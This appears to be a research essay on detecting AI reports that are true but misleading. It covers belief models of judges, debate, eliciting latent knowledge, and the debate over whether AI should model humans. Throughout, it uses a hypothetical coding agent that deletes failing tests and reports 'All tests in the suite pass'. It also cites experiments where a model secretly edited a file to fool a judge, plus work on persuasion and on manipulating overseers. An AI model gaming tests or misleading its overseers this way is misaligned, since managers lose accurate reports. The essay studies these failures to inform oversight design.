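Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Williams and others as further evidence that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Denison and others in which a model secretly edited a file so that a simulated judge would believe the model had completed a checklist. But Denison's team designed the rewards to be easy to exploit, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training. Training can also reduce the problem, as Abdulhai and colleagues showed in 2025 by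 rewarding a model for keeping a simulated listener's beliefs accurate.

### Interpreting feedback through the judge's beliefs

A judge's approval can still be useful if developers know what the judge thought they were approving. Lang and Forré give the example of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. People judging it by video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval taught the robot to put its hand there. If the developers had known what the judges believed, they could have rewarded grasping instead.

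Lang and Forré turn this idea into equations. Everything the agent does has *features*, such as working code or a security hole. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly the judge believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much the judge values it. Then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

Developers who know the ratings and the judge's beliefs can solve the first equation for the judge's values and put those into the second.

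Suppose the only features that matter are whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. The judge misses the security hole in program A and gives it 5 points because it works. This rating shows that working code is worth 5 points to the judge, but not how the judge values security holes. The developers' reward could even favor security holes without contradicting the rating. Then the judge sees program B, which works but has an obvious security hole, and gives it −3. A security hole must therefore be worth −8, so the developers can correct program A's rating to its true value, $5 - 8 = -3$, even though the judge still thinks 5 is right.

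Ambiguity remains if a different set of values would produce the same ratings but give the agent's behavior a different true value. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if this can't happen. For a model to be complete, the judge generally has to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time, though not in every case. If managers sometimes catch agents deleting tests, developers can learn how much managers dislike it and apply that to the cases managers miss, but if no manager ever catches it, the ratings contain no information about it.

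In a small trial, Lang and colleagues' earlier work applied this approach to four versions of the software-installation examples in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong strategy. Taking the judge's limited view into account produced the best strategy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so no one can tell from the ratings whether the judge would value those two successes differently.

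In practice, developers don't know which features a judge has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce a belief model that *covers* the judge's real one. Whatever the judge values, a covering model can reproduce both the judge's ratings and the true values, possibly using different features. For example, if a judge rates programs on "quality," and quality is correctness plus readability, a model with those two features can cover the judge's, provided that the beliefs it assigns the judge about correctness and readability add up to the judge's beliefs about quality. A covering model may leave more ambiguity than the real one, but if it leaves none, developers can use it to recover the true values.

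Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, since there is evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple combinations of such a model's activations. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Give the AI model what the judge saw, after adapting it to understand this as the judge would, and record its activations.
2. Train a simple probe to predict the judge's ratings from those activations.
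3. Give the unadapted model the complete record of what happened, and apply the same probe to its activations.

Adapting the model in the first step is the hardest part, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative. If the judge is only missing information, developers can withhold the same information from the model. But a model that has read about agents deleting tests may be more suspicious than the manager, even when neither can see the log. For judges who misunderstand what they see, Lang and Forré propose telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version.

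They acknowledge that a prompt might change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally. A model that had learned to talk like the manager might still represent the tests as deleted, and the probe would wrongly learn that he approves of deleting them. The proposal is still theoretical, and experiments would have to show whether any of the three adaptations avoids this problem.

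### Whether an opponent can expose the implication

Debate doesn't require developers to work out what the judge believes. If one debater says "All tests in the suite pass," the other can answer that the agent deleted 12 tests, even if the manager hadn't thought of that possibility. Burger expected a lawyer to uncover such facts by asking further questions, but in debate the opponent can volunteer them.

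The opponent has to foresee the manager's mistake. The agent may have done thousands of things that its report leaves out, and the opponent has to pick the one that would change the manager's mind. So it needs a listener model, which it can learn in training. If mentioning deleted tests tends to win debates, the opponent will learn to mention them more often.

The topic of the debate also matters. If the question is whether the report is true, pointing out the deletions won't win, because the report is true. The debaters have to argue about what the manager wants to know, such as whether the code works. Even then, neither has much reason to bring up a problem that doesn't affect the answer, such as a flooded cellar in a debate about a house's roof.

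An opponent can use misleading truths too. Suppose the code works and the agent has renamed 14 test files. The opponent says that the agent altered 14 test files, and the manager becomes suspicious. The first debater can explain in one sentence that the agent only renamed them. But if the opponent raises twenty such points and the first debater has time to answer only five, the manager may reject working code. Debate helps most when it takes less effort to correct a misleading statement than to make one.

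Experiments on debate have been encouraging so far. Lang and Forré report that Michael and colleagues (2023) found support for it on reading-comprehension questions. They also report that training debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth in experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024).

Wen and colleagues found the opposite, though they also used reading-comprehension questions and took some of their training data from the first two of those debate projects. One important difference is that their judges heard only one side. When the model quoted a fragment that seemed to support a wrong answer, nobody quoted the sentence that contradicted it. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the lack of an opponent caused the different result, but it fits the theory behind debate.

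The debate results measure whether judges reach the right answer. This is a good test for this purpose because a judge misled by true statements gets the answer wrong. But overall accuracy doesn't show how often debate corrects misleading truths in particular. Accuracy could rise because opponents expose lies, even if they still miss most false implications. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping human judges with AI doesn't test subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, in which Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people AI-written critiques of summaries. Lang and Forré say the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

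A more direct test would give debaters reports that imply something false even though every sentence is true, and measure how often the opponent mentions the fact that corrects the implication. Researchers would also need to try opponents built from different models, because two copies of one model would probably overlook the same implications.

### Translating what a system knows or predicting what people believe

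A system that wrote a misleading report may well have accurate information, so another approach is to get it to answer questions directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains ARC's report.

In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people check a camera to see whether the diamond is still there. A thief could tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. ARC's plan is to train a *reporter*, an additional component with access to all of the guarding system's information, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is safe. The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which translates the system's information into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which ignores that information and predicts what a person looking at the evidence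 would believe.

In the case of the deleted tests, someone asks the reporter whether the code works. A translator answers no, because the coding agent knows the code is broken. A simulator predicts what the manager would conclude from the agent's report and answers yes.

Training on people's answers doesn't reliably produce a translator. Suppose people label the answers to 1,000 questions, and misleading evidence leads them to get 50 wrong. A perfect translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favors the simulator. If people make no mistakes, the two get the same score, and the labels don't determine which one the developers will get.

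ARC considered about a dozen solutions and found none entirely satisfactory. In one, an expert who knows the truth labels cases that would fool an ordinary observer, as if the reviewer rather than the manager labeled the coding agent's reports. A reporter that simulated the manager would then do badly, but one that simulated the reviewer would do well until it encountered a trick that fooled her too. Another idea is to change how the guarding system works internally and see whether this disrupts the reporter's answers. It should disrupt a translator's answers but may not affect a simulator's.

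ARC also considered penalizing complicated reporters. Simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact the system already represents, so a penalty might favor the translator. But the penalty fails if the system stores its information in a form that is very hard to translate, such as the position of every atom in the diamond.

A listener model makes this worse. Suppose translation takes 100 units of complexity and simulating a person from scratch takes 300. The penalty then favors the translator. But if the overseer already contains a listener model and the reporter can use it by adding 20 units of complexity, the penalty favors the simulator.

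To catch the coding agent's misleading report, an overseer has to predict that the manager will think the code works and establish that it doesn't. If the overseer relies on a reporter that has become a simulator, both answers will come from a model of the manager. Both will be that the code works, so the overseer will approve the report. To prevent this, developers could check the second answer against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the result of running the original tests. But scalable oversight is meant partly for questions where no such check exists.

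Leaving out the listener model wouldn't remove the danger either. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the reporter needs a good model of human concepts to explain anything in terms people understand, and it can use the same model to predict what they expect to hear. Researchers who want to keep human models out of AI systems would therefore have to give up this kind of reporter too, or find a way for it to answer without knowing much about the people asking.

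## The case for keeping human models out of AI

Some researchers think the first very capable AI systems would be safer if they knew as little about people as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They observe that several leading proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, build human modeling into their basic setup, and they want more practical work on approaches that avoid it.

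### A transit system that looks good

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, whose developers want it to design mass transit for a new city. The developers are fairly confident but not certain that the AGI is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, some of them deliberately strange. The designs seem reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. The developers must then decide whether to give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes.

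How well reviewers' approval shows that a design is good should depend partly on whether the system that produced it models people. Kumar and Garrabrant separate what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as looking over a transit design for an afternoon. They worry about human models that predict the results of those procedures. A system without such a model can please its reviewers by designing good transit or by luck, but a system with one can also do so by working out what they like to see.

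Some invented numbers show what this does to the reviewers' approval. Suppose 30 percent of the designs a system might propose are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system doesn't model the reviewers, they also approve 10 percent of the bad ones, so the chance that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

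If the system models the reviewers and fits its designs to their tastes, they might approve 60 percent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good then falls to about 0.39, although the reviewers are just as careful as before. Knowing about people could also help the system design better transit, but it would have to raise the share of good designs from 30 to 72 percent for the reviewers' approval to be as reliable as it was without the human model.

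Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an *independent audit*, and compare it to an exam. A student's score reflects what they know if they studied the subject, but mostly reflects how well they take tests if they studied past tests. The reward models in RLHF are human models of this kind, since they predict what people will approve. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose while accuracy barely changed, as the argument would lead one to expect.

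Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. Developers who notice a flaw in a design will reject it, adjust the system and try again, so over many rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people audit the system, while a system with a human model can check every design it considers against that model.

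Transit is also an easier case than many, because a city can measure travel times and reliability without asking people what they think of a design. The worry is greatest where human judgment is the only test. One reader of the essay suggested checking for problems in advance by adding deliberate errors to the approval data, training the system on it, and seeing whether people whose judgment lacks those errors still find the results acceptable. If they did, that would be reassuring only about the kinds of error the developers thought to add.

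An overseer that models its developers raises the same concern. If they evaluate it by whether the reports it approves seem honest to them, it could learn to approve whatever they would find honest. They could audit it more independently by running the original tests and comparing the results with what readers believe.

### When a bug reverses the goal

Developers with a correct theory of safe AI could still make a mistake in programming it. Kumar and Garrabrant think the worst outcomes of such a mistake are more likely if the system knows a lot about human preferences. They give the toy example of a system with the wrong sign in front of its objective. A puzzle-solving system with that bug would avoid solving puzzles, but a system built to satisfy people would work against them.

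OpenAI once made this mistake on a small scale, while using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term, which kept the text fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The model could produce output this bad because it had learned from the ratings what people didn't want.

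A bug could also lead a system to hide its activities or manipulate the people in charge of it. Both are much easier with a good psychological model of those people, including the mistakes they tend to make and what they overlook. In Kumar and Garrabrant's words, human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space." Even without such a bug, if a system accurately represents what people value and tries to protect it, outsiders could influence the system by threatening those things.

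They also mention two speculative risks. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally. And because people pursue goals, a system that models them might come to contain a part that pursues its own goals. They think modeling people makes this only slightly more likely.

### The same score finds the best and worst report

The case of the deleted tests shows how close modeling is to manipulation. The company supplied 200 tests, the agent deleted the 12 that failed, and the code is broken. The agent has drafted three reports, all true. The manager is at first 50 percent confident that the code works, and an overseer uses a listener model to predict how each draft would change the manager's confidence.

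| Draft report | Likelihood if the code works | Likelihood if it is broken | Manager's confidence afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests in the suite pass." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| "I have finished working on the failing tests." | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| "I deleted 12 failing tests. The other 188 pass." | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The likelihoods are the manager's own expectations about what the agent would write. Since the code is broken, the last column is how far each draft would move him toward a false belief. Call it $d(u)$ for a draft $u$. An overseer that wants him to be well informed, and an agent that wants him to release the program, would choose

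$$u_{\text{overseer}} = \arg\min_u d(u) \qquad u_{\text{agent}} = \arg\max_u d(u)$$

The overseer picks the third draft and the agent picks the first. They use the same drafts, listener model and arithmetic, and differ only in whether they choose the lowest or highest score. A bug that reversed the sign would make the overseer recommend "All tests in the suite pass," and a fact-checker wouldn't flag that statement because it is true.

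An overseer that only blocks bad reports can also help an agent that is trying to mislead. If the overseer blocks any draft that scores above 0.25, and the agent can keep submitting drafts until one passes, the agent will end up with the most misleading draft allowed, which is "I have finished working on the failing tests."

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a selector of this kind to study persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn the AI system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For two open Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller Llama became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger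 commercial model. The system could have sent the reply with the lowest prediction instead, without any new training.

The gain was only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their 12 drafts were more alike. Scoring can only select among the drafts the speaker produces, so a listener model is less useful for misleading people when those drafts vary little. The same limit applies when the model is used to protect people. If all of the agent's drafts are misleading, the overseer can reject them but can't find a good one.

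Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, which people can change for good reasons. But the training and prompting methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This fits another difference between the two uses of a human model. Misleading people is easier than detecting misleading statements in that it doesn't require knowing the truth. An overseer scoring a draft needs to know that the code is broken, because otherwise it can't tell whether greater confidence is an error. A system whose only goal is to get the manager to release the program doesn't need to know whether the code works.

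### Collman's catch-22

Collman describes a dilemma about how much a system should know about its user. A system can't in general avoid misleading a user it doesn't have a good model of, so no standard can fairly require it to. But if a highly capable system does have a good model, it can mislead the user without getting caught, so a standard against misleading users protects them less.

For example, a pharmacist who knows that a customer is afraid of aluminum can reassure him about an antacid that contains it, or mention the aluminum to sell him a more expensive product.

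The second half of the dilemma weakens the safeguard that Evans and colleagues proposed, in which users ask a system whether its last answer was misleading. Collman accepts that this might deter falsehoods even if few users ask, as long as the penalties are high. Suppose that a misleading answer earns a developer 5 but brings a penalty of 500 if a user exposes it by asking. If one user in 50 would ask, the expected penalty is 10, which is more than the developer gains. But a system that models its users can mislead only those who are very unlikely to ask. If one in 1,000 of them would, the expected penalty is 0.50, which is less than the developer gains.

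Some evidence suggests that information about an individual doesn't yet make AI much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI systems personal information such as the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes their age, party and other details. On average this added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no method of using the information added more than 1 point. So most of the danger may come from a model of a typical reader, at least for political opinions. The experiments didn't test whether a system could identify which users would check its claims, and the catch-22 depends on that ability.

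Collman's dilemma is most severe when the system that talks to the user also holds the model of the user. It would be less severe if a separate overseer held that model instead.

### What a system can do without knowing about people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal faces serious difficulties. A system without human models might prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, but somebody would still have to use those abilities to bring about a better future. Developers would also have to specify tasks without relying on the system to infer what they mean, and written specifications usually leave out things people care about.

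Information about people is also hard to exclude. A system can hardly design a transit network without some idea of how people travel. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. And some human ways of thinking may be so useful that developers will want to copy them, which would also bring in whatever they reveal about human preferences.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks these difficulties are more fundamental than the essay suggests. He describes the problem in terms of bits of information, each of which halves the number of ways a system might behave. Picking one behavior from a million takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies only a few of those bits. Most of the rest are facts about what people want, and a system that has enough of them has a human model,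 even if its developers didn't intend it to. On this view, a system without human models will always be less useful than one with them, so building it would be viable only if nobody else was building systems with human models.

The difficulty of leaving out human models is more direct for a misleadingness check. Developers can describe a transit system partly in minutes and miles, but they can't use such units to describe what a reader will believe.

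### Can an overseer tell modeling from manipulation?

Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the question with Shah in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what he meant by saying that modeling is close to manipulation. He meant that people looking inside a system would have trouble telling which of the two it was doing.

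He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate someone from one modeling them for a legitimate purpose. If he is right, developers could enforce a rule against all thinking about people, but not a rule against thinking about them with bad intentions.

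The three draft reports show why this is plausible. An inspector would find representations of the manager, the drafts and the numbers 0.90, 0.70 and 0.05 in both the overseer and the manipulative agent. The two systems differ only in how they use the numbers. In a short program, an inspector could read the line of code that uses them, but in a large neural network there may be no single place to look.

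Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight. Developers could, for instance, look for internal signs of deception or examine what a system would have done in other circumstances. He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. For example, developers could use iterated amplification, which relies on human feedback, to train a physics system that knew little about people.

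Garrabrant replied that the feedback matters too if it covers the system's reasoning. Developers who reward a physics system only for correct answers tell it little about themselves. If they also judge how it reached them, their feedback reveals what they find clear, suspicious or convincing. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted making up. In a system for sales or marketing, which has to know about people anyway, he thought it would add perhaps 1 percent.

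Each approach has its own danger. A system that gets no feedback on its reasoning has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and its developers may not understand the result. But a system that gets this feedback learns about its overseers. Garrabrant wasn't sure which danger was greater and wanted researchers to study both approaches, especially since few were working on systems without human models. Shah thought that giving up oversight of reasoning would do more harm than good. His rough impression was that the path through human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to succeed.

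An overseer that checks for misleading statements has to predict people, so the source of its feedback makes little difference, which settles part of this disagreement. The remaining question is whether anyone can verify that the overseer uses its model of them properly. Garrabrant's pessimism about this has not been refuted, and Shah's optimism rests on methods that are still unproven for systems much more capable than people.

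### Hiding facts about people from a system

A less drastic idea is to let a system learn what it needs but hide from it the facts that would help it predict its judges. Paul Christiano considered this in 2021 as a way to stop a system from learning to say what people expect to hear instead of what it knows. If it couldn't predict people's answers, it might have to answer honestly. He gave several reasons to doubt that this would work.

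First, information about people leaks through what they make, since roads, books and computer programs all show something about how their makers think. A system could use those clues to predict its judges. Even if the clues weren't enough for a good prediction, the system might learn a mixture of honest answers and guesses about what people want to hear. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be tolerable, but it would make him uncomfortable.

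Second, the training itself supplies the information. Developers who teach a system to answer questions must show it which answers they consider correct. If they accept "All tests in the suite pass" as evidence that code works, a few hundred examples will teach the system what they infer from such reports, even if it has never read anything about programmers.

Third, the method becomes less reliable as systems improve, because developers have to keep a fixed set of facts secret from a system that is getting better at working things out. Christiano compares this to *security through obscurity*, which means protecting a computer system by concealing how it works. Security engineers generally prefer methods that remain safe even when an attacker knows everything except a secret key. Similarly, Christiano wants a method for AI that works even if the system understands people and its own training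 very well.

It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second AI system to extract facts about people from the first one's internal activity. But if the second system already knew those facts, its success wouldn't show that the first one had learned them. If it didn't, developers would have to make sure it couldn't learn them from another source. They also couldn't vary the hidden facts to see whether the first system's activity changed, because that would require retraining it in a world where people are different.

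Christiano said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed. Hiding information would defeat some of his specific arguments for why honest answers are hard to train.

### Language models have already read about people

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that researchers could make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default, for example by training it in a computer-generated virtual world rather than on text and video made by people. Language models, however, learn from human text. They can already predict many implicatures about as well as people can, and they can change people's minds.

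In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. People in the UK rated how much they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a control conversation on another topic, the debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

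The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from giving more information. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Removing human models might not remove the danger, because a system that knew little about people could still be very persuasive if it could produce many relevant facts. However, the researchers had told the AI systems to rely on information because earlier experiments had shown that it works on people, so the researchers had already done some of the human modeling themselves.

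The people in the experiments were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$). They would probably find a misleading truth at least as hard to notice, since even looking it up wouldn't expose it. Among people who took a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the persuasive effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this decline would help little if an auditor approved a system on the day they read its report.

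An overseer without a listener model would therefore have to check speakers that already model their readers fairly well. Withholding the model from the overseer wouldn't remove that ability from the speakers. Still, building a better listener model carries a risk. The Llama models in the 2025 experiments had also learned from human text, yet a reward model trained specifically to predict opinion change made them noticeably more persuasive. Even a system trained on most of the internet could become more persuasive if it stole an accurate listener model fitted to surveys of real readers.

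### Physics, mathematics and other tasks without people

The proposal makes more sense for systems that never learn much about people. Shah's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Garrabrant mentions systems that master Go by playing against themselves, and thinks something similar might work for parts of mathematics or physics. The results can also be checked independently. Chemists can measure a protein's shape, and a simple program can check each step of a formal proof regardless of how impressive the proof looks.

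A language model that answers only mathematical questions still knows whatever it learned from human text, so it is not a system without human models. To get the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, developers would also have to restrict its training data, and so give up the head start that human writing provides.

Confinement may also stop working as systems become more capable. Garrabrant worries that some powerful kinds of reasoning require thinking about agents in general, and that a system that can do this might find ways to influence whoever is running it without knowing they are human. Shah finds a system confined to science fairly reassuring if it is only somewhat smarter than people. But a far smarter one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agrees that confinement is a temporary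 measure for getting some useful work done while people look for a lasting solution.

Even so, Shah would like developers to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers can follow that advice without settling the rest of the disagreement, and they can apply it to some systems while training others on human text.

The results of such work still have to reach people. A system with no human model might prove a theorem that its developers have labeled "the protocol is secure," and a proof checker might confirm every step. In the theorem, "secure" covers attackers who can read messages but not attackers who can change them. An engineer who sees only the label and that the proof passed will conclude that the protocol is safe against both. Nobody tried to mislead the engineer, and the system couldn't have predicted the mistake, so someone or something else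 has to.

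## Designs that limit how much human modeling the check needs

The check requires predicting the engineer's mistake, but a separate system, or perhaps a person, can do this instead of the system that proved the theorem. Developers can therefore limit how much any one system learns about people by choosing where to put the knowledge of readers that the check needs.

Kumar and Garrabrant might be wary of such compromises. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they argue that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. But developers can apply this advice separately to each part of a check, for instance by giving the overseer a good listener model and the speaker none.

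| Design | Where the knowledge of readers is | What the design still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test readers | in the people who read the reports | reports that nobody tests, and rare misreadings |
| Narrow speaker, separate overseer | in the overseer | misreadings the overseer doesn't predict |
| Proofs and fixed forms | in whoever writes the specification or form | problems that person didn't foresee |
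| Disclosure of relevant evidence | in the judgment of what is relevant | facts the report includes but the reader overlooks |
| Typical-reader model | in the overseer, without data on individuals | readers with unusual beliefs |

Researchers have tested versions of disclosure and the typical-reader model on political claims and news headlines. The discussion below of the other designs, and of how all five would handle the deleted tests, is mostly analysis.

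### Asking people what they understood

A developer can keep listener models out of the software by testing reports on people. Readers who resemble the intended audience read a report and answer questions about it, much as in a consumer survey. The developer then compares their answers with the facts before anyone relies on the report.

To check the report "All tests in the suite pass," the developer might show it to ten managers who have never worked with this agent and ask how likely the code is to work. Ten other managers answer without seeing the report. If the first group averages 90 percent and the second 50, and the code fails the tests the company supplied, the developer holds the report back. This check doesn't need software to predict what a manager would think. The developer still has to choose a question, but an open one, such as "What would you do next?", could reveal a misunderstanding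 that the developer hadn't thought of.

The main problem is the amount of reading required. If ten people spend five minutes each on a report, a system that writes a million reports a day needs about 833,000 hours of reading a day, or more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Developers could therefore test only a sample, or only the reports behind important decisions. Ten readers are also too few to reliably find rare misreadings. If a report misleads one reader in ten, the chance that it misleads none of the ten test readers is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent.

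A developer who has paid for 50,000 answers will be tempted to save money by training a classifier on them to predict further answers. That classifier would be a listener model, so the design avoids listener models only as long as nobody trains on the answers.

### A speaker that knows only its subject

Another option is to use one AI system to predict readers and a separate one to do the technical work. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has described a system he calls *STEM AI* that could do the technical work. Its developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it wasn't modeling anything else.

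Eliezer Yudkowsky's *behaviorist genie* is a similar idea that allows a little human modeling. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes behaviorist genies as understanding the material world very well but human minds little or not at all. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, such a system may model minds only in ways its developers have approved in advance. For example, they might allow it a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, as long as the model isn't good enough for the system to manipulate them.

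Arbital describes two ways to build a system that limits how much it models people. In the first, the system detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. In the second, developers use algorithms they already understand and carefully limit what the system can do, so that it never becomes good at modeling people. If people have to approve each new topic, they may not keep up, since a system that tried to open one new topic about people every second would produce 86,400 requests a day.

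A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine a system that is under control until it starts thinking about people, since that would suggest a deeper fault. This second objection matters less for a misleadingness check, because even a harmless speaker is less likely to make statements that exploit the overseer's blind spots if it knows nothing about its readers.

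In the coding example, the speaker would know programming languages but very little about managers. It deletes the 12 failing tests and outputs a log showing that 188 tests ran and all passed. The overseer predicts that the manager will assume these are all the tests the company supplied, compares the log with the original 200, and adds a sentence about the deletions. If the overseer fails to predict that assumption, the manager is misled, as he would be with any other speaker, but this speaker did not choose the log in order to get past the overseer.

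### How verdicts teach the speaker about readers

The separation fails if developers train the speaker on the overseer's verdicts. Suppose the overseer approves "188 tests ran and passed" but blocks "All tests in the suite pass." If developers reward approved sentences, the speaker learns to prefer the first. After many such examples, it may be able to predict what the overseer expects readers to infer, even though nobody gave it any facts about people.

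The number of verdicts limits how much it can learn this way. If the overseer blocks 5 percent of reports, each verdict carries on average at most

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A million verdicts could therefore give the speaker up to about 290,000 bits, though many of them would repeat the same lesson. By Shah's reckoning, 20 bits are enough to pick one behavior out of a million.

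Developers who never train on the verdicts may still use them to decide which version of the speaker to keep. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop* optimization, and call the stronger kind that happens during training *in-loop*. If developers redesign the speaker after each of 50 rejections, the yes-or-no verdicts give them at most 50 bits of information. But if they also read the blocked reports and work out what was wrong, they can put much more than one bit into each new version.

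In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite news headlines that were accurate but misleading. When the models received an explanation of what was misleading, they fixed between 72 and 85 percent of the headlines on average, depending on the source of the explanation and how freely they could edit. When they received only the verdict that a headline was misleading, they fixed 17 percent. An overseer that returns its reasons would probably leak knowledge of readers to the speaker much faster than one that returns only a verdict.

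The same researchers warn that attackers could use a detector's output to make misleading omissions harder to detect. A speaker could also learn to do this during training without anyone intending it.

Developers can reduce the leak by rewarding the speaker only for technical results, such as whether its code passes the supplied tests. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest something similar for schemes like debate, whose technical findings might carry over to a setup that replaces human feedback with a purely algorithmic system. The overseer could still correct reports before they reach the manager, as long as its corrections never return to the speaker. Developers could also keep a second overseer, or a group of test readers, whose verdicts they never use to choose between versions. If reports increasingly passed the first overseer but failed the second, that would suggest a leak.

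### Proofs, specifications and fixed forms

Developers can also restrict the speaker's output so that readers have less to infer. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to fact-checking with formal methods, which produce proofs and other results that a second program can check. These methods can be very reliable for arithmetic. One system in the review, which checks financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

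Those claims were incorrect, though, and a proof protects much less against misleading ones. Kekatos and colleagues accept an objection from Chan and others that even a logically sound claim can mislead. They also note that a proof covers the formula given to the solver, which may not mean the same as the sentence a person wrote. If no one notices a translation error, the result is a "confidently wrong certificate," which is worse than no certificate because people trust it more.

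The deleted tests show how a proof can be correct and still mislead. Let $S_{\text{now}}$ be the tests in the suite after the agent has finished and $S_{\text{supplied}}$ the tests the company provided. The agent could prove the first of these formulas but not the second:

$$\forall t \in S_{\text{now}}: \text{pass}(t) \qquad\qquad \forall t \in S_{\text{supplied}}: \text{pass}(t)$$

The first formula stays true even if the agent deletes all 200 tests, because a statement about every member of an empty set has no exceptions. A developer who requires the second formula has anticipated that a manager will take "all tests" to mean the tests the company supplied. The developer therefore still has to model a human, but only once, when writing the specification.

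A program that monitors the agent while it works has a similar limit. Kekatos and colleagues note that a monitor can correctly assess every recorded event and still miss a failure that was not recorded. If the record begins after the deletions, the monitor will correctly confirm that every test passed.

A fixed form is easier for most people to use than a formula. Suppose that this time the agent deletes 3 of the 12 failing tests and rewrites the other 9 so that they always pass. The company requires it to fill in this form, and a simple program checks the entries:

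| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tests supplied | 200 |
| Tests deleted | 3 |
| Tests run | 197 |
| Tests failed | 0 |

"Tests deleted: 3" shows the manager the deletions that "All tests in the suite pass" would have hidden. But as with the formula, this works only because someone foresaw the deletions. Since nobody foresaw that tests would also be rewritten, the manager may conclude that 197 of the supplied tests pass, when only 188 do. The form might even make him more confident than an ordinary report would, because he could assume that a company that asks about deletions has asked about everything else that matters.

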